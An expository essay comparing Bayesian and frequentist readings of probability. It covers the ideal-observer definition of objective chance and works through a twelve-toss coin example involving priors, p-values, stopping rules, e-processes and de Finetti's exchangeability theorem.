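# Bayesian and frequentist probability, and whether probability can be defined without an observer

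## Belief, frequency and the ideal observer

Probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. A forecaster puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 30 per cent, a gambler puts the probability of heads at one half, and a physicist puts the probability that a radium atom will decay within a year at roughly 0.0004. Mathematicians largely agree on the rules for calculating with these numbers, but philosophers, statisticians and physicists have argued since at least the early nineteenth century about what the numbers describe.

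Bayesians read a probability as a degree of rational belief. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain is 30 per cent confident that it will rain, and a colleague with different data may be 60 per cent confident without either of them making a mistake. Frequentists read a probability as a rate of occurrence in repeated trials, so the same forecast means that rain follows about 30 of every 100 days like today. This rate does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it describes a series of trials, and it is unclear what it means for a single day or atom.

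Many people think that a single atom has a probability of decaying, and would have one even if nobody had ever thought about atoms. One way to make sense of this idea is to define the objective probability of an event as the degree of belief of an imaginary observer who reasons perfectly and knows all the laws of nature and the exact initial state.

Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) separates three concepts that people often confuse in everyday speech. The first is how strongly evidence supports a claim, as when someone says that a major Californian earthquake is probable in light of the geological data. The second is a person's confidence, as when someone is unsure about the weather in Canberra but thinks it will probably rain. The third is a physical concept, which seems to describe the atom when a physicist says that a radium atom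 will probably decay within 10,000 years. The ideal-observer proposal is an attempt to define this physical concept in terms of evidence and confidence.

### The rules of probability

The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave the rules their standard form in 1933. His elementary version has three:

- No probability is less than 0.
- Whatever is certain to happen has probability 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

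With a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. When two outcomes can happen together, we subtract the overlap. The numbers 1 and 3 are both odd and below 4, so the probability that the die lands odd or below 4 is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6. Kolmogorov also extended the addition rule to infinitely many outcomes. He conceded that this was an arbitrary restriction on the models he would consider, and some later writers rejected it.

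The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0. The probability that the die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

These rules don't specify what P stands for. The lengths, in metres, of the parts of a one-metre stick obey all three, but nobody considers length a kind of probability. The rules also don't determine the starting numbers. If each face of a die has probability 1/6, the rules determine the probability of "even", but they equally allow a probability of 1/2 for the face 6 and 1/10 for each of the others.

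### Credence and how evidence changes it

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Probability, Subjective and Objective*, a 2019 lecture note from MIT OpenCourseWare, the philosopher Agustín Rayo gives the example of Jones, who is 30 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and so has a credence of 0.3 in rain.

Credences can change with new information even when the facts they concern do not. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, in the translation of 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls, the other two hold only white, and someone is about to draw a ball from C. A person who does not know which urn holds the black balls assigns a probability of 1/3 to drawing a black ball. If she learns that A holds white balls, the probability rises to 1/2, and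 if she then learns the same about B, it rises to 1, although the colour of the balls in C has not changed.

Bayesians have a general rule for such changes, which they call conditionalisation. On learning E, and nothing more, a person's new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

The credence she held before taking the evidence into account is her prior, and the credence she holds afterwards is her posterior. To work out the posterior she usually needs Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability in two steps. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(E | H) × P(H), and it also equals P(H | E) × P(E). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(E) gives

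P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin without examining it, tosses it, and sees heads. Let H be the hypothesis that it is the two-headed coin, with a prior of 1/2, and let E be the result. If H is true, heads was certain, so P(E | H) = 1. The overall probability of heads was 1 × 1/2 for the two-headed coin plus 1/2 × 1/2 for the fair one, or 3/4. The posterior probability of H is therefore 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

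Counting cases makes the result look less like a trick. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proved the theorem this way in *Of the Calculation of Chances*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*. Out of 400 such draws, about 200 produce the two-headed coin, and all 200 tosses show heads. The other 200 produce the fair coin, and about 100 of those tosses show heads. The two-headed coin therefore accounts for about 200 of the 300 heads, or 2/3. A second head in a row would raise the credence that the coin is two-headed from 2/3 to 4/5, ten in a row would raise it to 1024/1025, and a single tail would reduce it to 0 permanently.

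Bayes' theorem and conditionalisation are easy to confuse. The theorem is arithmetic that holds for any numbers that obey the rules of probability, including frequencies. Conditionalisation is a claim about how a rational person should change her mind over time, and somebody could accept the theorem and still ask why she should conditionalise.

### Why credences should obey the rules

Psychologists have collected many examples of people whose degrees of confidence break the rules of probability. Two arguments, one from betting and one from consistency, are meant to show that these people are making an error of reasoning, not just showing unusual tastes.

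The betting argument goes back to the English philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 described probability as a measure of how far a person is prepared to act on a belief, and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the price she considers fair for a bet on it. If she would either buy or sell for 60 cents a bet that pays one dollar if a coin lands heads, her probability for heads is 0.6.

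Someone who has credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails on the same toss breaks the rules, because exactly one of the two will happen and so the credences should add up to 1. He considers 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and the same for a bet that pays $1 on tails. If a bookmaker sells him both, he pays $1.20 and gets $1.00 back, losing 20 cents however the coin falls. If his credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker could instead buy both bets from him for 80 cents and collect a dollar.

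Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose credences break the rules is open to one. In 1955 John Kemeny proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences follow the rules. Without the converse, the argument would give little reason to follow the rules, because people who followed them might be just as open to a Dutch book.

An obvious objection is that bets measure belief poorly. People can refuse to bet, or bet against their real opinion to exploit someone else. A bet can also affect its own outcome, since a person who stakes a large sum on sleeping well tonight may lie awake because of it. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach replied that a credence corresponds to the odds a person judges fair to both sides, whether or not anyone bets. This avoids the sleep problem but changes the argument. The man with a credence of 0.6 in both a claim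 and its negation is now wrong because he values the same thing in two ways, at $1.20 as a pair of bets and at $1.00 as a dollar, and not because he faces a sure loss. Ramsey seems to have had something like this in mind, since he thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are worded. His intention is still debated because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, he mentioned the bookmaker only in passing. The revised argument also needs the premise that bets which are fair individually are fair together, and it has little force against a person who has no single fair price because she would buy only at 40 cents and sell only at 60.

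Cox's argument does without bets. The physicist Richard Cox, in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961), building on an article of 1946, derived the rules from the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". He assumed that a reasoner attaches a number to each proposition in light of her information, and then asked what the numbers must be like if the logic of the propositions is to carry over to them. One requirement is that the plausibility of "A and B" should depend only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A, through some function F. But "(A and B) and C" is the same proposition as "A and (B and C)", so both groupings must yield the same number:

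F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is also smooth and increasing, the only solutions are multiplication and functions that become multiplication after a change of scale. This gives the product rule, from which Bayes' theorem follows. Cox also required that the plausibility of "not A" depend only on the plausibility of A, and that negating A twice give back its original plausibility. After a further change of scale, the numbers for A and "not A" add up to 1.

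In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in Cox's argument by constructing a small, finite set of propositions whose plausibilities meet Cox's requirements but cannot be turned into probabilities by any change of scale. The equation for F constrains it fully only if x, y and z range over a dense set of values, and a finite set of propositions supplies only a few. Defenders answer that a rational person should be able to extend her scheme to further questions, such as the results of any number of extra coin tosses, which fill in the missing values. This answer is reasonable, but it adds an assumption. Someone who denies that plausibility comes in single numbers will reject Cox's first step, much as someone with no single fair price for a bet can avoid a sure loss to the bookmaker.

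Together, the two arguments make a good case that precise credences should obey the rules of probability, but they do little to show that probability exists independently of an observer. Someone who has credence 0.99 in heads and 0.01 in tails before every toss of an ordinary coin is coherent. No bookmaker could be certain of profiting from his bets, although any bookmaker would expect to.

### Frequency, chance and determinism

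The problem with this bettor concerns how coins behave. The relative frequency of an outcome is the share of trials of a given kind that have it. If a coin lands heads 507 times in 1,000 tosses, the relative frequency of heads is 0.507. Anyone can check frequencies, and insurers rely on them. Frequentists identify probability with frequency, either in actual trials or in a hypothetical longer run. Mill saw the connection differently. He wrote that if an actuary finds that five in every hundred people of some age live to seventy, the figure is a good guide to the next hundred only because it reflects the balance of causes that prolong and shorten life at that time and place.

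Chance is a probability that would exist in the world even if no one held any beliefs. Rayo's example is a particle of the isotope seaborgium-256, which he says has a 50 per cent probability of decaying in the next 8.9 seconds. Unlike a frequency, this probability is supposed to apply to the single particle, even if no other of its kind ever exists. De Finetti thought that chance did not exist. In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and classed objective probability with phlogiston, the cosmic ether and witches. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reprints the preface with comments in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist*.

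De Finetti's slogan that probability does not exist still causes arguments. The statistician David Spiegelhalter concluded in *Nature* in 2024 that probability probably does not exist, but that it is useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, objects that de Finetti regarded probability as the logic of coherent belief, not as a useful fiction, and denied only that it exists in nature the way mass and temperature do. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*, considers the fuss misplaced because straight lines and real numbers do not exist in that sense either, and are parts of models that people use to describe the world. This is fair up to a point, but a surveyor's straight line approximates something on the ground, and the dispute about chance is over whether the number 0.5 approximates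 anything in the atom.

*Probability in Deterministic Physics*, by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, describes a deterministic theory as one in which the laws and the state of the universe at any one time allow one to deduce its state at every other time. A deterministic world could still be unpredictable to everyone in it, because nobody can measure its state exactly. Karl Popper held that objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism, and that determinists therefore had little choice but to treat probability as subjective. Ismael disputes this view, but she calls it well-received common sense. De Finetti thought determinism was irrelevant. If someone has to guess digits from a table, it makes no difference to her whether they are random or come from the 2001st to the 3000th decimal places of π, as long as she does not know them.

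### From Laplace's intelligence to the ideal observer

De Finetti's guesser is ignorant of something that she could have worked out. The ideal observer is the opposite case, a reasoner with no ignorance of that kind left. The definition runs as follows:

*The objective probability of an event is the credence that a perfectly rational observer would have in it if she knew all the dynamics and the exact initial conditions.*

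The initial conditions are the exact state of a system, or of the whole universe, at a starting time. A variant fixes what the observer knows by a date:

*The objective probability of an event at time t is the credence that a perfectly rational observer would have in it if she knew everything about the world up to and including t, and nothing about what happens after t.*

Let C be the observer's credences before she has any information, D the dynamics, I the initial conditions and H_t the complete history of the world up to time t. The basic version sets the objective probability of A equal to C(A | D and I), and the time-indexed version sets it to C(A | D and H_t).

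A perfectly rational observer obeys the rules of probability, which in Rayo's formulation give every necessary truth a probability of 1, so she knows all of mathematics. A person may reasonably have credence 0.1 that the 10,000th decimal place of e is a 5, but this observer's credence is 0 or 1. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys thought that in theory everyone's credence should be 0 or 1, since the rules of mathematics already settle the answer. The length of a calculation also never stops the perfectly rational observer from drawing a conclusion from the dynamics.

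The two versions differ if the dynamics leave some things open. Suppose that a seaborgium particle exists at noon and that its decay is a matter of real chance. An observer who knows the history of the world up to noon has credence 0.5 that the particle decays within 8.9 seconds. If it has not decayed by then, the time-indexed probability of that event has fallen to 0, while the probability of decay within the next 8.9 seconds is again 0.5. The basic version, with the beginning of the universe as its starting time, assigns the noon decay one fixed probability, which is tiny because so much else had to happen before the particle could exist. In a deterministic world, the two versions agree. The dynamics fix everything given either the initial state or the history up to t, so both versions give 1 to whatever happens and 0 to whatever does not.

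Laplace had this second sort of world in mind. In 1814 he imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every being at one instant, and is able to analyse these data. It would describe the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom in one formula, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". He saw human astronomy as a faint likeness of this intelligence. In 1456 a long-tailed comet terrified Europe. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted another return. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace supposed that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a comet, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

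Laplace's all-knowing intelligence would have no use for probability, because nothing would be uncertain to it. He described probability as relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge, and he measured it by counting the cases about which we are equally undecided. Those who now define objective probability through an all-knowing observer use the same imagined being to support the opposite conclusion, that probability does not depend on what we know.

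Mill at first disagreed with Laplace. In the first edition of *A System of Logic*, he objected that ignorance is no basis for calling two outcomes equally probable, and that experience must first show them to be equally frequent. He later withdrew the objection and came to agree with Laplace. Probability, he wrote, is a name for the degree of ground that someone has for expecting an event, and "every event is in itself certain, not probable". In his example, we know nothing about a man but his name. When we learn that he is in the last stage of consumption, the probability that he will die within the year changes completely, though nothing about his death or its causes has changed. Mill meant the expectation that present evidence warrants, which need not be what anyone actually expects. For scientific purposes, he insisted on evidence about frequencies or their causes.

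For Laplace and Mill, a person who knew everything would have no use for probabilities. The idea of objective probability became more promising once physicists had a theory whose laws are explicitly about probabilities. Ismael observes that physics textbooks usually date the arrival of objective probability to quantum mechanics. If the laws of nature don't determine when an atom decays, then someone who knows the laws and the whole past is still uncertain when it will decay, and her uncertainty doesn't come from a gap in her information.

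Rayo's MIT course *Paradox and Infinity* uses the time-indexed version, which he calls the Objective-Subjective Connection. It equates the objective probability of A at time t with the subjective probability that a perfectly rational agent would assign to A, given perfect information about the world up to t and none about later times. Rayo first presents this as a link between two kinds of probability. He treats it as a further claim that there is nothing more to objective probability than this link.

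In the list of errors for his textbook, MIT OpenCourseWare's *On the Brink of Paradox* (2019), Rayo also corrects a "serious omission" in the Connection. Perfect information about the past is not enough for the agent to know how probable anything in the future is. She might know every decay that has occurred and still wonder whether the particle's half-life is 8.9 seconds or 9. The Connection is plausible only if she is also certain how each possible history up to t fixes the objective probabilities at t. Rayo concedes that this assumption may be controversial. In the versions above, the observer's knowledge of the dynamics serves the same purpose.

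The definition resembles a view some philosophers hold in the theory of evidence, that the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence is the credence a perfectly rational agent with that evidence would have. Anna-Maria Eder defends a view of this kind, and Timothy Williamson argues against it. The ideal observer is the extreme case, in which the evidence is everything there is to know except the future. Both views require that perfectly rational people with the same evidence agree. The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that ideally they should. Laplace was not surprised, however, that actual people reach different results from the same data, especially on complicated questions.

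### Five tests for a definition

In 1966 the philosopher Wesley Salmon set three requirements for any interpretation of probability: it should make the mathematical rules true, it should be possible in principle to find out the values, and the values should be useful as a guide to life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the third requirement into several more specific ones. Five tests, some of them from that list, matter most for a probability that is supposed to be a feature of the world.

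An objective probability, in Rayo's sense, must not depend on any actual believer. De Finetti's credences do depend on one, by design. The ideal observer's credences seem to qualify as objective, since the definition concerns what she would believe and she does not have to exist. Similarly, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if it is never dropped. But the definition requires a fact about what she would believe. If two perfectly rational observers with the same total knowledge could have credences of 0.5 and 0.7, the definition would not determine a single probability.

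The definition must also allow values other than 0 and 1. Assigning 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one obeys all of Kolmogorov's rules, but no one would call the result a theory of probability. In a deterministic world, the ideal observer's credences are exactly this assignment. How much that matters depends on how strictly one applies the test. Hájek asks only that intermediate values be conceptually possible, and they are, because a world with chancy laws is conceivable. A stricter test would require the definition to give the usual probability of one half for a coin toss, whatever the laws of our world turn out to be.

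A definition of objective probability is circular if understanding it requires the notion of objective probability. Critics have long made this objection to Laplace, whose "equally possible" cases look very much like equally probable ones. The ideal observer in Rayo's repair raises the same worry. If the dynamics she knows include the statement that a seaborgium particle has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within 8.9 seconds, then her credence of 0.5 merely repeats a chance that was already there.

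More probable events generally happen more often, and a definition of objective probability should explain why. The law of large numbers explains part of this. If the probability of heads is 0.5 on every toss and the tosses are independent, the share of heads will lie between 47 and 53 per cent with a probability of about 0.95 in 1,000 tosses and above 0.999999 in 10,000. However, these conclusions are themselves statements of probability, and the law holds for any numbers that obey the rules of probability. If the probabilities are someone's credences, the law shows what she should expect to see, but not why the coins land as she expects. An observer who only watches also cannot be the reason why about half of the particles decay within one half-life.

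Finally, an objective probability should guide belief. Someone who knows that one event is objectively more probable than another should be more confident that it will happen, and David Lewis's Principal Principle makes this exact by requiring credence to match known chance. The ideal observer has a clear advantage here over a bare frequency or an unexplained physical quantity, because one can always ask why either of those should govern anyone's opinions. She has made no mistakes and overlooked nothing in the past, so a person who learned that her credence in the noon decay was 0.5 would have no reason to prefer another number unless they had information from the future.

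## Twelve coin tosses as read by Bayesians and frequentists

A woman tosses a coin twelve times, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. Let θ be the coin's bias, the probability of heads on any one toss, so a fair coin has θ = 1/2. For now we can treat θ as an ordinary unknown quantity, like the weight of a sealed parcel, although de Finetti denied that such a quantity exists and proved a theorem that shows how to do without it.

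### How the answer depends on the prior

A Bayesian starts with a prior over the possible values of θ. A common choice is the uniform prior, which gives equal credence to intervals of equal length, so that she has credence 0.1 that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the same for 0.8 to 0.9. If the bias is θ, any particular sequence of nine heads and three tails has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because the probabilities of the separate tosses multiply. Following Bayes' theorem, she multiplies her prior by this expression and rescales the result so that her total credence is 1:

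posterior density of θ = 2860 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

This curve is a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 4, written Beta(10, 4). Thomas Bayes worked out the general case in his essay of 1763. In modern terms, as *Bayes' Ball Statistics* explains, m outcomes of one kind and n of the other lead to Beta(m + 1, n + 1). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so each head adds 1 to the first parameter and each tail adds 1 to the second.

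The mean of Beta(10, 4) is 10/14, or 0.71, which is also her credence that the next toss will land heads. It is slightly below the observed share of heads, 0.75, because the prior still has some weight. Her credence that the coin favours heads is the area under the curve to the right of 1/2, about 0.95.

A second person thinks the coin is ordinary change and that few such coins are badly unbalanced. His prior is Beta(50, 50), which puts about 95 per cent of his credence between 0.4 and 0.6. Updating a uniform prior on 49 heads and 49 tails would give the same distribution, so twelve more tosses barely change his view. His posterior is Beta(59, 53), with a mean of 0.53, and his credence that the coin favours heads is about 0.72.

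Neither of them gives any credence to the coin being exactly fair, since there is no area above a single point on a smooth curve. A third person gives exact fairness a credence of 1/2 and spreads the other half uniformly over all possible biases. A fair coin gives nine heads in twelve tosses with probability 0.054. If the bias comes from the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 12 is equally probable, so nine heads has probability 1/13, or 0.077. Nine heads is therefore only 1.43 times as probable under the uniform prior as under exact fairness. After the tosses, her credence in exact fairness falls from 0.50 to 0.41, and her credence that the coin favours heads is 0.56.

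After the same twelve tosses, three people have credences of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.56. All three obey the rules of probability and update correctly. Objective Bayesians, who hold that a body of evidence permits only one rational credence, need a further principle to choose among the priors.

### The frequentist test of fairness

A frequentist does not assign a probability to θ, because this coin's bias does not vary from trial to trial. She asks how often a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided as this one. The answer is the p-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the hypothesis under test and all the other assumptions of the analysis are true.

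Suppose she had planned to toss the coin twelve times. Twelve tosses can produce 4,096 sequences, all equally probable for a fair coin, and 299 of them have nine or more heads. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results that lean towards heads, is 299/4,096, or 0.073.

Now suppose she had planned to keep tossing until the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss. The results at least as extreme are now those with nine or more heads before the third tail. This happens exactly when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails, which is true of 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. Many scientists call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that convention, the same twelve tosses are significant evidence against fairness under the second plan but not under the first.

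The example is usually credited to Lindley and Phillips's *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (1976). An online textbook sets out both calculations in its section *The likelihood principle*.

Neither p-value is the probability that the coin is fair. The third Bayesian above still has credence 0.41 in exact fairness after seeing a result that is significant under one of the two tests. P-values and credences are easy to confuse here because the first Bayesian's credence that the coin favours tails, 0.046, falls between the two p-values. But a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the coin is fair, whereas a posterior is a probability distribution over the coin's bias, given the observed result.

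The two schools' intervals differ in a similar way. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value of θ in at least 95 per cent of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. For twelve planned tosses, a standard exact method gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.95. The 95 per cent describes the method, and a strict frequentist assigns no probability to whether this particular interval contains θ. A 95 per cent credible interval is a range that a Bayesian believes contains θ with probability 0.95, given her prior and the data. With the uniform prior, it runs from 0.46 to 0.91. Most people want to interpret a confidence interval this way, but that requires a prior, which the frequentist has not supplied.

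| Nine heads, three tails | Twelve tosses planned | Stop at the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| 95% confidence interval for θ | 0.43 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.95 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 95% credible interval, uniform prior | 0.46 to 0.91 | 0.46 to 0.91 |

### Why the stopping plan matters to only one school

The Bayesian figures are the same in both columns because a constant factor cancels. With twelve planned tosses, there are 220 ways to arrange nine heads and three tails, so the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. If the experiment stops at the third tail, the last toss must be a tail, which leaves 55 arrangements and a probability of 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Each expression, as a function of θ with the data fixed, is the likelihood. The first is four times the second for every value of θ, and this factor cancels when the Bayesian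 rescales her credences to add up to 1.

The likelihood principle generalises this point by holding that two sets of data with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about θ. Bayesians with a fixed prior follow it automatically, but p-values violate it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds the condition that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown bias itself. If an assistant knew the bias and stopped the tosses early for coins that favour heads, the length of the experiment would be a clue about θ.

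Many Bayesians consider it absurd that the p-value depends on the experimenter's plan. The p-value for twelve tosses includes the probabilities of ten, eleven and twelve heads, none of which occurred, and the plan determines which such results to include. Howson and Urbach called this "a decisive objection to the whole approach", according to Phenomenal World's *Who cares about stopping rules?* (2018).

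John Pratt illustrated the problem with a story retold in *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026). An engineer measures some voltages, all below 10, and a statistician analyses them. The statistician then notices that the engineer's meter cannot read above 10, so he has to redo the analysis to allow for high readings it would have cut off. She says that she has a second meter for high voltages and would have used it if necessary, so he returns to the original analysis. The next day she discovers that the second meter was broken, and he tells her that he must change the analysis again, even though the readings are the same.

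In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two assumptions that many frequentists accept. One is that a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to θ carries all the evidence about θ. The other is that if an experimenter flips a coin to choose between two instruments, only the instrument she used matters. Critics, including the philosopher Deborah Mayo, have disputed the derivation. If the derivation is valid, a frequentist has to reject one of these assumptions or give up p-values.

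### The frequentist reply

Frequentists answer that error rates are properties of procedures. "Toss twelve times" and "toss until the third tail" are different procedures, and a threshold strict enough for one may be too lax for the other. A p-value describes how often a procedure would mislead its users, so it must depend on what they would have done if the tosses had come out differently.

This reply is more convincing when a researcher checks her results repeatedly and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. Patra and Jha simulated studies of two groups with no real difference between them, allowing up to 100 looks at the data. The researcher wrongly announced an effect in 37.6 per cent of studies, rather than the nominal 5 per cent. If she could keep collecting data without limit, she would always reach p below 0.05 eventually. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing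 success probabilities* (2024) considers someone who tosses a fair coin until the share of heads is a chosen number of standard deviations from one half. Such a deviation is certain to occur eventually, so she can get a p-value as small as she likes.

Mayo describes a similar case in *Blogging the likelihood principle* (2012). One investigator decides in advance to take 169 measurements and finds that their mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, just enough for significance. Another keeps measuring until the mean is that far from zero, and happens to stop at 169. The likelihoods are proportional, so the two results are equivalent under the likelihood principle. Yet the second investigator was bound to reach significance eventually, even if the true mean was zero.

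A Bayesian can face the same kind of problem. Suppose someone with a uniform prior tosses a fair coin until her 95 per cent credible interval excludes 1/2. This is also sure to happen eventually, and she will then have a high credence that a fair coin is biased. Peter Armitage raised a similar worry at a London meeting in 1959. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the record of the discussion, he accepts that posterior probabilities "do not depend on a stopping rule". Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley thought this favoured Bayesian methods, but Armitage thought it counted against them.

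Bayesians usually answer that this person gave exact fairness no credence to begin with, so she had already ruled out the case in which she is sure to go wrong. The third person, who gave exact fairness a credence of 1/2, is much better protected. She becomes 95 per cent confident that the coin is biased only if the result is at least 19 times as probable under an unknown bias as under a fair coin. If the coin is fair, the probability that the ratio ever gets that high is at most 1/19, no matter how she decides when to stop. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* likewise finds that the procedure that guarantees a tiny p-value rarely produces a large likelihood ratio.

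The stopping rule is therefore harmless to a Bayesian whose prior gives the true hypothesis appreciable probability. That is a substantial condition, and a frequentist can reasonably want protection that doesn't depend on trusting anyone's prior. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) takes a position of this kind and is "unapologetic" about violating the likelihood principle. Its proposed method can obey the principle if it allows for every possible stopping rule at once, but this weakens the conclusions, so it makes sense only for someone who does not know the stopping rule.

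### Tests that allow any stopping plan

In recent years statisticians have developed frequentist tests whose error rates hold whatever rule the experimenter uses to decide when to stop. The main tool is the e-process, which Chugg and colleagues explain as a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis under test, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the coin is fair, her expected capital cannot exceed one dollar, however she bets and whenever she quits. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 shows that the probability of her capital ever reaching 1/α dollars is then at most α. She can therefore watch every toss, reject fairness if she ever has 20 dollars, and wrongly reject a fair coin at most 5 per cent of the time.

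Suppose that before each toss she divides all her money between heads and tails in proportion to the credences of someone with a uniform prior. She bets half on each side for the first toss, and if it lands heads, she bets two thirds on heads for the second. Each winning bet returns twice the stake. After nine heads and three tails, in any order, she has $1.43, whether the plan was to stop at twelve tosses or at the third tail. The third Bayesian above multiplied her odds by the same 1.43.

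It is also far below $20. A gambler who had decided in advance to bet as though θ were 3/4 would have $4.81, the most that any fixed guess about θ could have earned. The reciprocal of her capital, 0.21, is a p-value that is valid under any stopping rule, but it is larger than the 0.073 from a test that relies on the plan of twelve tosses. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, an e-value method led to false alarms in 2.2 per cent of studies, well below the permitted 5 per cent, which suggests that it is similarly conservative.

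*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that these tests are formally equivalent to methods that medical statisticians already use to change a trial while it is running. One version of the test is the same as Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s with his rule for stopping in favour of the hypothesis removed. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applies the method to survey experiments that collect answers one respondent at a time.

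E-processes remove the most embarrassing difference between the two columns of the table, but they do not settle the argument. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of evidence depends on how the analyst chose to bet. An extreme gambler who staked everything on the exact sequence that occurred would have $4,096. It is also unclear whether e-processes in general can handle Pratt's voltmeter. Their guarantee is still a frequency, because it concerns how often a gambler betting on fair coins would go broke or get rich, so anyone who wants to know how confident to be that this coin favours heads still needs a prior.

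### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

So far both schools have treated θ as a property of the coin. This was a problem for de Finetti, because a credence about θ looks like a credence about an objective probability, and he did not believe in objective probabilities. His solution begins with a judgement about tosses alone.

A person regards a series of tosses as exchangeable if her credence in a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order. For three tosses, her credences in HHT, HTH and THH are equal, as are her credences in HTT, THT and TTH. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) emphasises that this judgement concerns her information, not a physical property of the sequence.

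De Finetti proved the theorem for sequences with two outcomes in 1931 and extended it to other quantities in 1937. It applies to someone who regards a series as exchangeable however far it continues. For any such person there is a distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that her credence in any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is

P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence for a coin with known bias θ, and the integral averages it over all values of θ, weighted by μ. As *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes it, her credences are the same as if someone had drawn the coin's bias at random from μ and then tossed that coin repeatedly.

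With three tosses and a uniform μ, the formula gives these credences:

| Sequences | Calculation | Credence in each |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | ∫ θ³ dθ | 1/4 |
| HHT, HTH, THH | ∫ θ²(1 − θ) dθ | 1/12 |
| HTT, THT, TTH | ∫ θ(1 − θ)² dθ | 1/12 |
| TTT | ∫ (1 − θ)³ dθ | 1/4 |

The eight credences add up to 1. Someone certain that the coin was fair would have a credence of 1/8 in each sequence. These credences are also exchangeable, but that person's credence in heads on the next toss would stay at 1/2 whatever had happened. The first person's credence in heads also begins at 1/2, but it rises to 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. She can learn from experience because exchangeable tosses need not be independent.

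The theorem can fail if the series has to end. Suppose a bag contains two tickets marked H and one marked T, and someone draws all three without putting any back. HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/3, so the order makes no difference. But HHH is impossible, and the formula can give it probability 0 only if all the weight is on θ = 0, which would make every ticket a T. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that the assumption of an infinite sequence is crucial for this reason. A real coin can be tossed only a finite number of times, so the person has to form an opinion about tosses that will never take place.

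De Finetti thus translated claims about unknown biases into claims about credences in tosses. The probabilist David Aldous writes in *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) that where a frequentist assumes independent draws from an unknown distribution, a Bayesian puts a prior on the possible distributions, which is logically equivalent to treating the data as exchangeable. The prior on θ then summarizes her credences about sequences, and she need not believe that anything in the coin corresponds to θ.

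She does have to judge that order is irrelevant, and she may have good reason not to. If the twelve tosses had been nine heads followed by three tails, she might suspect that someone had switched the coin. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) points out that de Finetti did not consider exchangeability a requirement of rationality. He also studied a weaker judgement, partial exchangeability, which would suit someone who tosses two different coins and thinks that it matters which coin she tossed, but that the order of each coin's tosses is irrelevant.

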